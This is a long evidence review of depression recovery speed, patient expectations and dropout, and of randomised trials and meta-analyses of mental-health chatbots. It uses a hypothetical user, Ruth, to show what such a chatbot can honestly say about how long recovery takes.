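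Vittengl, Clark and Jarrett (2005) found that sudden gains were about as frequent among patients taking a placebo pill as among those in cognitive therapy. They also found that, among patients who had responded to cognitive therapy, those with sudden gains later had more depressive symptoms. That conflicts with the average result in Shalom and Aderka's meta-analysis, so a sudden gain doesn't guarantee that a patient will stay well.

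Some sudden gains are probably noise. In *A permutation test to probe the statistical significance*, researchers shuffled the scores from a therapy trial between patients at each session, so that each sequence mixed scores from different people. The trial had 52 sudden gains, and the shuffled data had about 29 on average over 10,000 shuffles. The real number was clearly higher than chance would produce, but chance could account for more than half of it.

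Nobody can reliably predict who will have a sudden gain either. Tang and DeRubeis found that patients had often changed their minds about something important in the session just before a sudden gain, but Lemmens and colleagues note that later researchers mostly failed to confirm a link between these gains and changes in patients' thinking. An app therefore has no good basis for telling Ruth that a breakthrough is coming, or that she needs one.

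### What an early response predicts

People who improve early usually end up less depressed, though many slow starters improve too. *The Roles of Early Response and Sudden Gains on Depression Outcomes* (Singla, Hollon and colleagues, 2019) studied 245 adults in Goa, India, with moderately severe or severe depression. Local counsellors, who had no background in mental health care before their training, offered them six to eight sessions of behavioural activation. By the third session, 61% of the patients had halved their PHQ-9 depression score. These early responders averaged 5.3 at three months, compared with 10.8 for everyone else. At twelve months the averages were 6.6 and 11.0.

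The patients who did not respond early had started at an average of 17.5, so they too had improved by almost 7 points at three months. They had also attended fewer sessions (an average of 3.8, compared with 5.5), but early response still predicted the outcome after the researchers adjusted for this. A chatbot that told people like Ruth in week 3 that it wasn't working for them would be giving up too soon on some who would have improved.

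Singla and colleagues also tested how well early improvement separates patients who later reach remission from those who don't. If patients were paired at random, one from each group, the patient who reached remission would have the bigger early improvement in about 71% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. That is accurate enough to help a clinician decide whose treatment to review, but not to tell Ruth how hers will turn out.

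### Sorting patients by their pattern of change

Singla and colleagues' results divide the 245 patients into four groups.

| Pattern during treatment | Patients | Depression afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Early response with a sudden gain | 87 | Lowest scores at 3 and 12 months |
| Early response without a sudden gain | 63 | Little different from patients with neither |
| Sudden gain without an early response | 8 | Doing well at 3 months, but not at 12 |
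| Neither | 87 | Higher scores at 3 and 12 months |

Singla and colleagues' results suggest, but don't firmly establish, that a steady early improvement is worth much less than a sudden one. The researchers counted a sudden gain only if the patient's score never rose again from one session to a later one. This kept patients who got worse again during treatment out of the sudden-gain groups, so those groups were bound to look better at the end. The 63 gradual early responders are also too few to support a firm conclusion.

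A larger study shows how much people differ even when their treatment lasts equally long. Stulz and colleagues studied 6,375 clients, nearly all from university counselling centres. Among those who stayed for 26 sessions or more, the standard deviation of the improvement rate was larger than its average. If the rates follow a bell curve, about 18% of these clients made no progress or got worse over the first 20 sessions, while the average client improved. Stulz and colleagues warn against treating average curves as "trajectories that every client should follow".

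### The case for a single session

Some of the best evidence for keeping a chatbot brief comes from trials of single-session interventions, which teach one idea or skill in one sitting. *The efficacy of an online self-administered single session intervention* (Ball, Meiser-Stedman and colleagues, 2025) describes a British trial of an online video for people aged 14 to 18. The video promotes a growth mindset, the belief that personal traits can change. Participants either watched it or joined a waitlist, and reported their symptoms again a month later.

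*Little Treatments, Promising Effects?*, by Schleider and Weisz, combined the results of 50 randomised trials of single-session interventions for young people. The trials had 10,000 participants, and the sessions reduced mental health problems, including depression and anxiety, according to Northwestern University's *Single session interventions significantly reduce mental health issues for youth and adults* (2025). Schleider, who had trained to give therapy lasting weeks to years, told the university that the result surprised her. Her team's later paper, *Single-Session Interventions for Mental Health Problems and Service Engagement*, examines 24 systematic reviews covering 415 trials. It points out that most people who need help can't get it and that many who do get it go only once. If many people will also open an app only once, that is a reason to put its most useful material first.

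The average benefit is small, though. A small effect is about 0.2 standard deviations, or roughly 1 point on the PHQ-9, which would take Ruth from 16 to 15. A free half-hour session with that effect could be worthwhile across a million people, but Ruth would still have moderately severe depression.

Much of the evidence also comes from young people, who often recover without help. *One-year recovery rates for young people with depression and/or anxiety* found that 54% of those who received no specific treatment recovered within a year. As people on a waitlist get better on their own, the treated group's small early advantage is likely to fade, and a trial that ends after a month is too short to show this. Comparing one session with a waitlist also can't show whether five sessions would have helped more.

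A person can need only one session with an app and still recover slowly. Ruth could spend half an hour learning to plan one worthwhile activity a day, never open the app again, and take four months to get well. Advocates of slow recovery sometimes conflate how long people take to recover with how long they need a tool.

### What a chatbot can truthfully say

If Ruth asks how long recovery will take, a chatbot could tell her that some people feel much better within a few weeks, others take months, and some need a different treatment. It could add that bad weeks are common even among people who recover. It would only be guessing if it told her that her own recovery will take months, although that reasonably describes many people's depression.

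The chatbot should be just as careful once it has her scores. If she drops from 17 to 10 in a week, it can say that this is a big improvement and that the next two scores will show whether it lasts. If she is back at 14 two weeks later, it can tell her that setbacks like this are common and that she is still doing better than at 17. It shouldn't tell her that real recovery is always gradual, because she might dismiss a sudden improvement that would have lasted.

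## What do patients expect, and does changing it help?

Telling Ruth that recovery takes months could change two of her expectations. *Clinician Interventions and Participant Characteristics That Foster Adaptive Patient Expectations for Psychotherapy* (Constantino, Ametrano and Greenberg, 2012) defines an outcome expectation as a patient's belief about how much a treatment will help. A duration expectation is a belief about how long it will last. Ruth might be confident that therapy will work but assume it will take three weeks, or she might expect a year of therapy that won't help. Advocates of slow recovery want people like her to expect a longer treatment, but the danger is that she will also expect it to help less.

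### Do hopeful patients do better?

Hopeful patients do slightly better than others. The largest meta-analysis, by Constantino and colleagues (2018), combined 81 samples totaling 12,722 patients. *Leveraging expectation effects to improve outcomes* (Schaeuffele, Haering and colleagues, 2026) reports its result as a correlation of 0.18, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. An earlier version with 46 samples found a somewhat weaker link.

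A correlation of 0.18 between how hopeful patients were at the start and how well they did is small. About 56% of the more hopeful half would end up in the half with better results, compared with 44% of the less hopeful half.

Even this small link may not mean that expecting to improve helps people recover. Constantino and colleagues cite studies in which patients expected less from treatment if they had more severe symptoms, several disorders or general hopelessness. Many of those patients would probably do worse whatever they expected. Hopelessness is also common in depression, so low expectations can be part of the illness.

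Hope could plausibly help in at least two ways, though. In one study of anxious patients, those who expected more from therapy did more of their homework, and those who did more homework became less anxious. In other studies, hopeful patients formed a better working alliance with their therapists. The homework finding matters more for an app, because its users have to practise new skills without anyone following up.

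Few experiments have tested whether raising hope improves results. In 1964, researchers interviewed some patients before therapy to explain how it works, what patients and therapists do, and what difficulties often come up. The researchers also told these patients that treatment would work within four months. They attended better and improved more than patients who weren't interviewed. This is mildly encouraging for advocates of slow recovery, because "within four months" is both hopeful and fairly slow. But the interview had several parts, and we can't tell which helped.

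Constantino's team later ran a pilot with 14 depressed patients. Seven had cognitive therapy with extra work on their expectations, and seven had cognitive therapy alone. Depression and hopelessness fell more in the first group early on, but the difference had disappeared by the end of treatment.

### How fast people expect therapy to work

In 2008 the psychologists Joshua Swift and Jennifer Callahan reported that people expect therapy to work much faster than it does. They asked about 110 people what share of patients recover after a given number of sessions. A thesis with matching data, *Expectations of the Duration and Effectiveness of Psychotherapy*, gives the fullest set of answers. The table compares those answers with the curve reconstructed earlier from Howard's figures and with two clinic studies that Swift and Callahan used.

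| Sessions | Expected share recovered | Share improved on Howard's curve | Share recovered in the clinic studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 21% | |
| 4 | 41% | 35% | 7% |
| 8 | 62% | 50% | 8% and 22% |
| 15 | 72% | 64% | |
| 26 | 77% | 75% | 31% |

The participants' guesses are fairly close to Howard's curve, though they look very optimistic next to the clinic studies. Howard's group counted people who had measurably improved, whereas the clinic studies counted people who had recovered. The 8% and 31% also come from a training clinic, where the therapists are students. If a chatbot tells Ruth how long people usually take, it has to make clear whether that is the time to feel noticeably better or to be free of depression.

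A wrong guess about how long therapy takes matters mainly if people act on it. Callahan cites several studies in which clients rarely attended more sessions than they had expected at the start. Someone who expects to be well by session 5 may decide at session 6 that therapy has failed, and quit just before it would have helped.

### How many people drop out?

Swift and Greenberg (2012), in *Premature Discontinuation in Adult Psychotherapy*, combined 669 studies with 83,834 clients and found that 19.7% dropped out of therapy. The rate varied with clients' age and diagnosis and with therapists' experience, but not with the type of therapy. A 1993 meta-analysis of 125 studies had put the dropout rate at 47%.

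The dropout rate also depends on what counts as dropping out, and Swift and Greenberg describe five definitions. Suppose Ruth agrees to twelve sessions, comes to four, skips the fifth and never returns. By then her PHQ-9 score has fallen from 16 to 4.

| A client has dropped out if she... | Has Ruth dropped out? |
|---|---|
| attended fewer than a minimum number of sessions | Yes, if the minimum is above four |
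| did not finish the planned treatment | Yes |
| missed an appointment and never came back | Yes |
| left too early in her therapist's judgement | Perhaps, especially if the therapist hasn't seen her latest score |
| left before she had reliably improved and reached a normal score | No |

Under the first three definitions, a clinic could lower its dropout rate by persuading Ruth to attend eight more sessions she doesn't need. A company that counts every user who stops opening its app as a dropout has the same problem.

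### An experiment with 63 clients

Swift and Callahan then tested whether telling people how long therapy takes would keep them in it. In *Decreasing treatment dropout by addressing expectations for treatment length* (2011), they randomly assigned 63 adults seeking therapy at a university training clinic to an education group of 31 or a control group of 32. The education group learned about the dose-response research before their first appointment. They stayed in therapy longer than the control group (effect size 0.55) and were 3.55 times as likely to complete it.

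Since at most 100% of the education group can have completed therapy, a ratio of 3.55 means that at most 28% of the control group, or nine people, did. The ratio alone doesn't show how much dropout fell. If completion rose from 20% to 71%, dropout would fall from 80% to 29%, but if it rose from 10% to 35.5%, dropout would fall only from 90% to 64.5%. Kathleen McCoy, writing for Swift's university, reported that informed clients were three times less likely to leave early, which doesn't follow from the ratio.

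The effect size is also imprecise because the study was small. A standard approximation gives a plausible range of about 0.05 to 1.05, so the true effect on length of stay could be anywhere from negligible to large.

Even if the effect is real, it might not help Ruth. The main results concern attendance, and people who stay in therapy longer don't necessarily get better. The clients all came from one clinic, and they had human therapists. An appointment with a person gives someone a reason to turn up that an app user lacks.

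In *Introducing the Association of Psychology Training Clinics' Collaborative Research Network*, Callahan, Gustafson and colleagues (2014), including Swift, used the same message in a larger group of six training clinics, but it did not reduce dropout. On average, 69.4% of clients left early, and the most common result at the end of treatment was no reliable change in distress.

Clients who expected a longer treatment did attend more sessions, as in earlier research, but they were also more likely to have had therapy before. Perhaps they learned from that experience both to expect a long treatment and to keep going. If so, giving newcomers the same expectation would not make them behave the same way. In guidance for trainee therapists, a supplement to the 2014 study, Callahan still calls the message highly effective, but relies on the 2011 result, which should count for less than the six-clinic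 result.

The research closest to chatbot use comes from therapy by typed messages. *Relationship between Expectation Management and Client Retention in Online Cognitive Behavioural Therapy* (Ekberg, Barnes and colleagues, 2015) analysed the first sessions of 147 British clients with depression, who could have up to ten sessions with a human therapist. Some therapists went straight to questions about the client's situation, some first explained what would happen next, and some also described what would come after that. Clients who got the fullest explanation stayed for 1.4 more sessions than those who got none, but the plausible range ran from -0.2 to 3.0, so there may have been no difference.

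The therapists also chose how to begin, so other differences between them or their clients could explain the result. If the explanations did help, it was by describing what people would be doing, such as setting goals in the second session. The explanations didn't include a warning that recovery would take months. An app might keep more people like Ruth by telling them what they will do next week than by telling them how long recovery will take.

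Clinics have other ways to keep people coming. *Interventions to Increase Attendance at Psychotherapy* found an overall effect size of 0.38 across 31 randomised trials of such methods.

### Could a warning take away hope?

The main objection to the slow-recovery message is that it could make people worse. A placebo effect is a benefit from expecting a treatment to help, and a nocebo effect is a harm from expecting it to fail or hurt. If Ruth hears that she will feel bad for months, she might see no point in practising anything this week. She might also take every bad morning as proof that the chatbot was right.

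Honest information doesn't have to lower expectations. *Optimizing Treatment Expectations and Decision Making Through Informed Consent for Psychotherapy* (Gerke, Pauls and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with 122 adults who had mental disorders, most often depression, and were not in therapy. Everyone received an 80-page brochure about psychotherapy. Half also had a 35-minute video consultation, in which a psychologist explained how therapy works, described its benefits and side effects, and helped them decide whether they wanted it. Two weeks later, people who had the consultation expected more from therapy, scoring 7.26 on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 6.57 in the other group. The effect size was 0.73 at two weeks and 0.53 after three months.

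Right after the consultation, 15% of that group feared negative effects from therapy, compared with 3% of the other group. Two weeks later, the groups no longer clearly differed.

Gerke and colleagues didn't test a warning about slow recovery, so Ruth might still lose hope after hearing one. Their psychologists also spent more time on how well therapy works than on its risks, and gave each person individual attention, while about a third of the brochure-only group hadn't looked at the brochure. The consultation made people more hopeful and more motivated, but after three months they were no more likely than the brochure-only group to have sought or used treatment. The researchers didn't measure whether symptoms improved.

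The consultation's reassurance about early worsening in therapy would be risky in an app. The psychologists compared this worsening to sore muscles after exercise, and Schaeuffele and colleagues suggest telling patients that it shows they are dealing with difficult things. A therapist who says this will see the patient again next week and can change course. Someone who is getting steadily worse and has only a chatbot to talk to could take the same reassurance as a reason to carry on.

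Expectations seem to matter about as much in digital treatment as in face-to-face therapy, according to an analysis of individual patients' data cited by Schaeuffele and colleagues. They also cite ten studies with 1,588 participants in which people's willingness to use a digital treatment depended most on how much they expected it to help. A gloomy first message could therefore put Ruth off before she has tried anything.

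The evidence on depression is mixed. *Does outcome expectancy predict outcomes in online depression prevention?* found that people's expectations did not predict their symptoms at the end of an online programme. Small links appeared at a later follow-up, but the researchers could not rule out chance after correcting for the number of tests.

*Optimizing expectations in an internet- and mobile-based intervention for depression* (Schaeuffele, Heinrich and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which people with higher expectations were more likely to respond to an online programme and another in which they took longer to respond. The paper suggests that very optimistic people may do worse because the gap between their expectations and their experience hinders improvement. On that view, promising Ruth quick relief could slow her recovery.

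Researchers have designed a trial with 720 German adults to test whether changing expectations helps. Everyone will get the same six-module programme, but the researchers will falsely tell half of them that the modules were chosen to suit them individually. Halfway through, some participants will get a phone call about their expectations, some a supportive call on other subjects, and some no call. The researchers will measure depression up to 12 weeks after the start. App makers couldn't honestly copy the false claim even if it works, but they could use the phone calls.

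### What people believe about the chatbot

Ruth's beliefs about the chatbot itself can also affect how helpful it seems to her. In 2023 Pataranutaporn and colleagues asked 310 people to spend about half an hour with a mental health chatbot, according to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*. They told one group that the chatbot cared about users, another that it had no motives, and a third that it would try to deceive them. In each group, half talked to GPT-3, an early large language model, and half to ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s.

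Most people who were told that the chatbot cared believed it (88%), but only 44% of those warned about deception believed the warning. The "caring" group rated the chatbots higher for mental health advice, although every group used the same chatbots. Their conversations also grew more positive over time. According to AFP (2023), the researchers concluded that it might be good to give users "lower or more negative expectations". That could keep people from trusting a chatbot too much, but the study didn't test whether it would help anyone with depression.

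Later research also suggests that ratings can be misleading. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) found that ratings of language models reflect users' expectations more than the models' performance. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), people expected to do better with a computer mouse if they thought it had AI support, but they neither did better nor rated their results more highly afterwards.

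Some users dislike chatbots that try to sound caring. In *User Perceptions of an LLM-Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal of Stress* (2026), one participant called the chatbot's "mimicking empathy" annoying, while another felt it was at least trying to be understanding.

A company therefore can't conclude from high user ratings that its chatbot works. Users may just have liked how the company described it. The PHQ-9 is also a self-report, so hope could influence Ruth's answers. But its questions are about her symptoms, so her answers probably depend less on her opinion of the app.

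### Wording for a first conversation

Callahan advises trainee therapists to start by asking how many sessions the client thinks she will need. If the answer is realistic, the therapist can confirm it. If it isn't, the therapist can try to change the client's mind or choose a smaller goal. For example, a student who is moving home in two months could work only on her insomnia.

A chatbot could begin in the same way. Suppose Ruth, who has just scored 16 on the PHQ-9, says that she hopes to be better in a couple of weeks. The chatbot could reply:

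> Many people with depression get better with treatment. Some feel clearly better within a few weeks, many need several months, and some need a different kind of help. If one approach doesn't work, there are others to try. Let's look at your scores together in six weeks, on 12 March, and decide whether to carry on, change something or find you other support. If you get worse, we'll do that sooner. I can't tell how long it will take you, and most of the research is about therapy with a person, not a chatbot.

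Each part of this reply could easily go wrong in either direction.

| | Quick-fix claim | Discouraging claim |
|---|---|---|
| Time | You'll be yourself again in two weeks | It will be months before you notice any change |
| Hope | This works for everyone who sticks with it | Depression comes back whatever you do |
| Review | Just keep chatting and you'll get there | There's no point checking your score before summer |
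| Evidence | Science proves that our AI beats depression | Nobody knows whether any treatment works |

The first sentence gives a range because people differ so much, and it says "clearly better" because "recovery" is ambiguous. If the chatbot promised Ruth she would be well in two weeks, she might give up in the third. Telling her she would notice nothing for months would be wrong for many people, as Forand and colleagues' results show. The end of the sentence tells her from the start that needing other help is common, so she is less likely to see needing it as her own failure.

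The second sentence offers hope without promising success. It uses "many" rather than "most" because Schaeuffele, Heinrich and colleagues put response rates at only 40% to 50% for both psychotherapy and digital programmes. In Gerke and colleagues' trial, the psychologists told people that about eight in ten people who have therapy improve more than those who don't. Ruth could easily take that to mean she has an 80% chance of getting well, when it only compares treated people with untreated people. Telling her that the method works for everyone who sticks with it would be worse, because she would have to blame herself if it failed. Depression often returns, but telling her that it will return whatever she does would be untrue and would give her no reason to try.

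The third sentence sets a date for a decision, which neither alternative in the table does. Six weeks is a judgement, based loosely on when Forand's patients first responded. Callahan recommends that clients expect 13 to 18 sessions, which she considers long enough to do the work but short enough to keep some pressure on. A review date could provide some of that pressure, and the chatbot should call it a review so that Ruth doesn't expect to be well by then.

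Without the fourth sentence, Ruth might wait for her review date even as her symptoms get worse. The sentence also avoids suggesting that getting worse means the treatment is working.

The last sentence covers two uncertainties. Research on groups can't show how long one person will take, and findings about human therapists may not apply to chatbots. The quick-fix claim omits both, while the discouraging one omits the evidence that therapy helps. The limits come after the reason for hope because Gerke and colleagues presented risks alongside benefits and found that expectations rose. No one has shown that this order works in a chatbot. A company could find out by randomly giving some users this reply and others the same reply without the first sentence, then comparing their PHQ-9 scores after three months, including those of users who had left.

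Tone may matter too. Constantino and colleagues describe an experiment in which anxious people who expected to improve did well only if the therapist who explained the treatment was warm and enthusiastic, while those with low expectations did well only if the therapist was cooler. If Ruth had answered that nothing ever helps, the chatbot could give her the same facts but should probably sound less cheerful.

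## What have chatbot trials found in the first weeks?

Depressed people who use a chatbot for a few weeks usually improve more than people on a waitlist, typically by 1 to 4 points on the PHQ-9. The advantage often disappears when researchers also give the comparison group something to use, such as a workbook or ChatGPT. Most of these trials end within three months, so they measure early improvement but not whether it lasts.

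An early trial in 2017 tested Woebot, a scripted chatbot that teaches cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT). American college students used either Woebot or an e-book for two weeks, and depression fell more in the Woebot group. The results came from only 56 students, according to *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026). Research was still limited six years later, when *Systematic review and meta-analysis of AI-based conversational agents for promoting mental health* (2023) covered 35 studies but could pool only 15 randomised trials.

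### The Therabot trial

Therabot is a generative chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College trained on their own material, based on established therapy methods. Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*. According to a summary by CTBH, the Dartmouth research centre where Heinz works, the researchers recruited 210 adults through ads on Meta's platforms. After screening, they sorted them into groups with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They then randomly assigned 106 people to Therabot and 104 to a waitlist. The app prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for another four.

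Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* reported that people with depression had a "51% average reduction in symptoms". That figure compares Therabot users' symptoms after eight weeks with their own at the start, and leaves out the waitlist group, whose scores also fell. Heinz and colleagues' paper gives the average fall in PHQ-9 scores for participants with depression in both groups.

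| | Therabot | Waitlist | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 4 weeks | 6.13 | 2.63 | 3.50 |
| After 8 weeks | 7.93 | 4.22 | 3.71 |

Therabot users' depression scores fell by 7.93 points, or 51% from a starting score of about 15.5. If the waitlist group started at the same level, its scores fell by about 27% without a chatbot. The waitlist group improved slightly more than half as much as Therabot users did. The best estimate is that Therabot lowered scores by a further 3.7 points.

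Ruth's starting score of 16 is close to that average. After eight weeks, with a typical result, she would score about 8 if she used Therabot, which is still mild depression, or about 12 if she were on the waitlist.

Almost all of the difference between the groups appeared in the first four weeks. Over the next four weeks, Therabot users improved by another 1.8 points and the waitlist group by 1.6.

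CTBH reports that 95% of those with access to Therabot tried it, and that they averaged 260 messages, 24 days of use and 6.18 hours in total. Dartmouth equates this with about eight therapy sessions, but the comparison holds only for the time spent. Six hours in short bursts, some in the middle of the night, may work quite differently from eight appointments.

Staff also stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies from Therabot, including medical advice. Heinz told Dartmouth that no generative AI is ready to work in mental health entirely on its own. Because the trial tested a chatbot backed by a clinical team, a company that copied only the chatbot could get worse results.

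The study's senior author, Nicholas Jacobson, told Dartmouth that the results were comparable to those of the best outpatient cognitive therapy. But nobody in the trial received therapy from a person, so his comparison is between Therabot's users and different people in other studies. Dartmouth describes the participants as diagnosed, whereas National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* describes them as adults with clinically significant symptoms. People who answer an online ad and pass a screening questionnaire may differ from patients a clinician has diagnosed.

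In *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms*, Cheng (2026) gives the trial the top evidence rating, "Excellent". The rating is fair in that the researchers assigned people at random and had a comparison group, but that group was a waitlist, which has weaknesses that randomisation can't fix.

### Why early improvements look bigger than they are

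Natural remission and regression to the mean probably each explain some of the improvement in both Therabot groups. Regression to the mean is the tendency of people with unusually high scores to score closer to their own average the next time. It affects any trial that admits people because their scores are high.

Suppose 300 people each have PHQ-9 scores that vary around a long-term average of 10. In any given week, 100 of them score 7, 100 score 10 and 100 score 13. A researcher who admits everyone with a score of 10 or more to a trial gets 200 people with an average of 11.5. A month later, those 200 are spread across all three scores again and average 10. Their average has fallen by 1.5 points, although their underlying depression has not changed.

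This happens equally in both groups of a randomised trial, so comparing the groups removes it, but a before-and-after figure like "51% reduction" still includes it.

Waitlists, however, do affect the difference between groups, because people on them know they haven't received the treatment. Some may put off looking for other help because they expect to get the app later, and others may be disappointed. People who got the app know they are expected to feel better, and they report their own symptoms. In *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots*, Gong, Yao and colleagues (2026) reviewed 29 trials and judged 16 to be at high risk of bias because participants or staff knew who was getting which treatment.

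Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, report that in a six-week trial, users of the Flourish app had more positive emotions than a waitlist group (effect size 0.33) and also felt less lonely and more resilient. Comparison with a waitlist can't settle whether what the app taught caused these benefits. Cachia and colleagues acknowledge that some of them could come from feeling supported or wanting to please the researchers. Two of the authors work for the company that makes Flourish, and a third advises it and owns shares.

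The statistical evidence for Flourish is also fragile. The researchers tested whether the groups changed differently over time on 11 measures of wellbeing and found statistically significant differences on 8. The smallest p-value was 0.013, meaning that a difference at least that large would occur about 1.3% of the time if the app had no effect. A strict correction for running 11 tests would require a p-value below 0.0045, which none of the 8 results meets.

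Flourish had no significant effect on depression, anxiety or stress, even compared with a waitlist. That isn't surprising, because the researchers recruited ordinary students, many of whom had few depressive symptoms to begin with, and estimate that the students used the app for only 5 to 20 minutes a week. Still, the trial isn't evidence that a chatbot relieves depression.

Dropout can distort the results even more than a waitlist. Suppose 100 people with a depression score of 16 start using a chatbot. Sixty stay to the end and improve by 7 points on average, while forty leave after improving by 1. The average improvement is 4.6 points, but a researcher who counts only those who stayed will report 7. If everyone on the waitlist completes the final questionnaire and improves by 4 points on average, the chatbot's advantage will appear to be 3 points instead of 0.6.

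Researchers can reduce this problem by analysing everyone they assigned, including those who left, but must then estimate the missing scores. Gong and colleagues found that 16 of the 29 trials they reviewed analysed only the people who finished. On average, 22% of participants dropped out.

Loss to follow-up can be much higher outside randomised trials. *Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance With a Large Language Model–Enabled Mental Health* followed users of a chatbot called Clare without a comparison group. Several mental health scores changed among users who completed the later surveys, but these groups were small and selected, and the paper warns against attributing the changes to Clare.

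### Chatbots against something else people can use

In a tougher test, the comparison group also gets a treatment or tool. Both groups then have something to do and some reason for hope, so a difference between them is more likely to come from something specific to the chatbot.

Kuta and colleagues compared ChatMind with ordinary ChatGPT, running on the GPT-4o models of late 2024. ChatMind is a therapy app that asks users what they want to change and helps them find a small step towards it. The researchers told both chatbot groups to have nine conversations over three weeks, and a third group only filled in questionnaires.

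PHQ-9 scores fell 2.67 points more with ChatMind and 2.47 points more with ChatGPT than in the questionnaire group. The two chatbots differed by only 0.19 points, and neither was significantly better than the other on depression, anxiety or wellbeing. On a second depression questionnaire, which also covers how far depression disrupts daily life, neither chatbot group clearly improved more than the questionnaire group.

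Either chatbot could still have a worthwhile advantage that this pilot was too small to detect. The plausible range for the difference in PHQ-9 scores runs from 2.6 points in ChatMind's favour to 2.2 in ChatGPT's. The researchers had planned a sample large enough to detect only a very large effect.

Many participants also dropped out. Kuta and colleagues' text implies that 37% didn't complete the final survey, while their table lists 52% as dropouts. In the table, the dropout rate was higher with ChatMind (66%) than with ChatGPT (47%) or questionnaires alone (44%). People who liked AI more at the start were more likely to stay, and they may also have been more likely to report that it helped.

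If a general assistant relieves symptoms about as well as a therapy app in the first three weeks, a company can't justify a specialised product, such as a companion built around slow recovery, by its early results alone. The company would have to show that the product works better over a longer period or handles risk more safely.

*Conversational AI Agents for Mental Well-Being* (2025), however, reports a small trial that assigned 60 Afghan women to plain GPT-4, GPT-4 instructed to listen supportively and without judgement, or a waitlist. Anxiety and depression fell most in the group using the supportive version. The paper concludes that the instructions matter more than the model alone. With about 20 women per group, the result justifies a larger trial but not much more. That trial would be worth running because instructions are easy to write and could include what the chatbot tells people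 about how long recovery takes.

McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026) recruited 540 American adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety for a much larger trial, reported in *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*. For six weeks, one group had Limbic Care, an app that teaches CBT through conversation, and the other had a digital workbook with the same lessons. The researchers paid people to fill in surveys but not to use either product.

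People opened the app 2.4 times as often as the workbook and spent 3.8 times as long using it, but depression and anxiety fell by similar amounts in both groups. This is stronger evidence than Kuta's pilot because the researchers designed the trial to detect much smaller differences, and 83% of each group completed the last survey. Most of the researchers work for Limbic, which makes the app, so they had an incentive to find that the app worked better.

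The trial can't show whether both products worked or neither did, because every participant was given one of them. The participants started with an average PHQ-9 score of about 10, and some of their improvement was probably natural remission or regression to the mean. The trial does suggest that the conversation itself added little to the lessons, at least over six weeks.

*Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, by Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, reports one of the largest trials of 2026. It assigned 995 distressed Israeli students to twelve weeks of a conversational AI platform, face-to-face group therapy or a waitlist. The AI group's depression scores (PHQ-9) fell by 2.0 points more than the waitlist group's. On anxiety, the AI group beat group therapy by 2.17 points and the waitlist by 2.15.

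The AI group had almost the same lead on anxiety over both of the other groups, so group therapy apparently did no better than waiting. Perhaps the groups didn't suit these students, or few of them attended. Either way, we can't infer much about how the chatbot would compare with a therapy that did reduce anxiety. For depression, the researchers claim an advantage only over the waitlist.

*AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* (2026) reported a trial in which people in treatment improved far more than those on the waitlist. It made little difference whether a human therapist wrote the feedback or an AI wrote it and a psychologist checked it. Someone who saw only the comparison between AI feedback and the waitlist might have credited the AI with a benefit that came from the course.

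*Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials* (Druart, Faria and colleagues, 2026) is a published plan for a review of the comparison groups in these trials.

### What the trials show together

Recent meta-analyses have found small to moderate average effects on depression, and the newest estimate is the smallest. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) describes a *Journal of Medical Internet Research* review of generative AI, reported on 30 November. The table compares that review with two others from 2026. The last column converts each effect into PHQ-9 points, assuming a standard deviation of 5.

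| Review | Chatbots covered | Trials in the review | Effect size for depression | Plausible range | PHQ-9 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Described by Yesil, November | Generative | 20 | 0.21 | 0.02 to 0.41 | About 1 |
| Yuan and colleagues, November | CBT | 10 | 0.40 | 0.17 to 0.62 | 2 |
| Gong and colleagues, May | CBT | 29 | 0.55 | 0.40 to 0.70 | Almost 3 |

The newest result is uncertain as well as small. When the reviewers used a stricter method of calculation, the plausible range was -0.04 to 0.46, which includes the possibility of no effect. They rated 14 of the 20 trials at high risk of bias and only 2 at low risk. They also found no significant effect on anxiety.

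In Gong and colleagues' review, rule-based and AI-based chatbots had similar effects (0.59 and 0.52). Sixteen of its 29 trials used chatbots with fixed rules, and eight of the ten trials in Yuan and colleagues' review used chatbots that retrieve prepared replies. The reviews also differ in whom the trials recruited and what they compared the chatbots with, so differences between their results are weak evidence that generative chatbots work less well than the older scripted ones.

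Other reviews found effects in the same range. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions*, pooled 11 trials and found an effect of 0.46, but could not rule out zero. The trials' results were more consistent once the reviewers left out the 2017 Woebot trial. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions*, a review of earlier reviews, reports a pooled effect of 0.26 from 18 trials. At least half of those trials lasted four weeks or less.

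The reviews disagree about whether the effect is smaller when chatbots are tested against an active comparison group. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, found an effect of 0.41 among university students when the comparison group received nothing or a light intervention. They found no reliable benefit when the comparison group also had an active conversation partner. Gong and colleagues found an effect of 0.60 against active comparisons and 0.49 against passive ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

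The reviews' results probably differ partly because they define active controls differently. Gong and colleagues include usual care and activities that take up a similar amount of attention, so an e-book that a student never opens counts as active, although it is hardly a tougher comparison than a waitlist. Shao and colleagues' result fits the Kuta and Limbic trials better and is more useful to someone who already has ChatGPT on her phone.

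The trials' results also vary widely around the average benefit of 0.55. Gong and colleagues calculated that the true effect in a new, similar trial would probably fall between a very large benefit of 1.23 and a slight harm of 0.13. A company that cites the average can't assume that its own chatbot would achieve it. They rate the certainty of the depression evidence as low.

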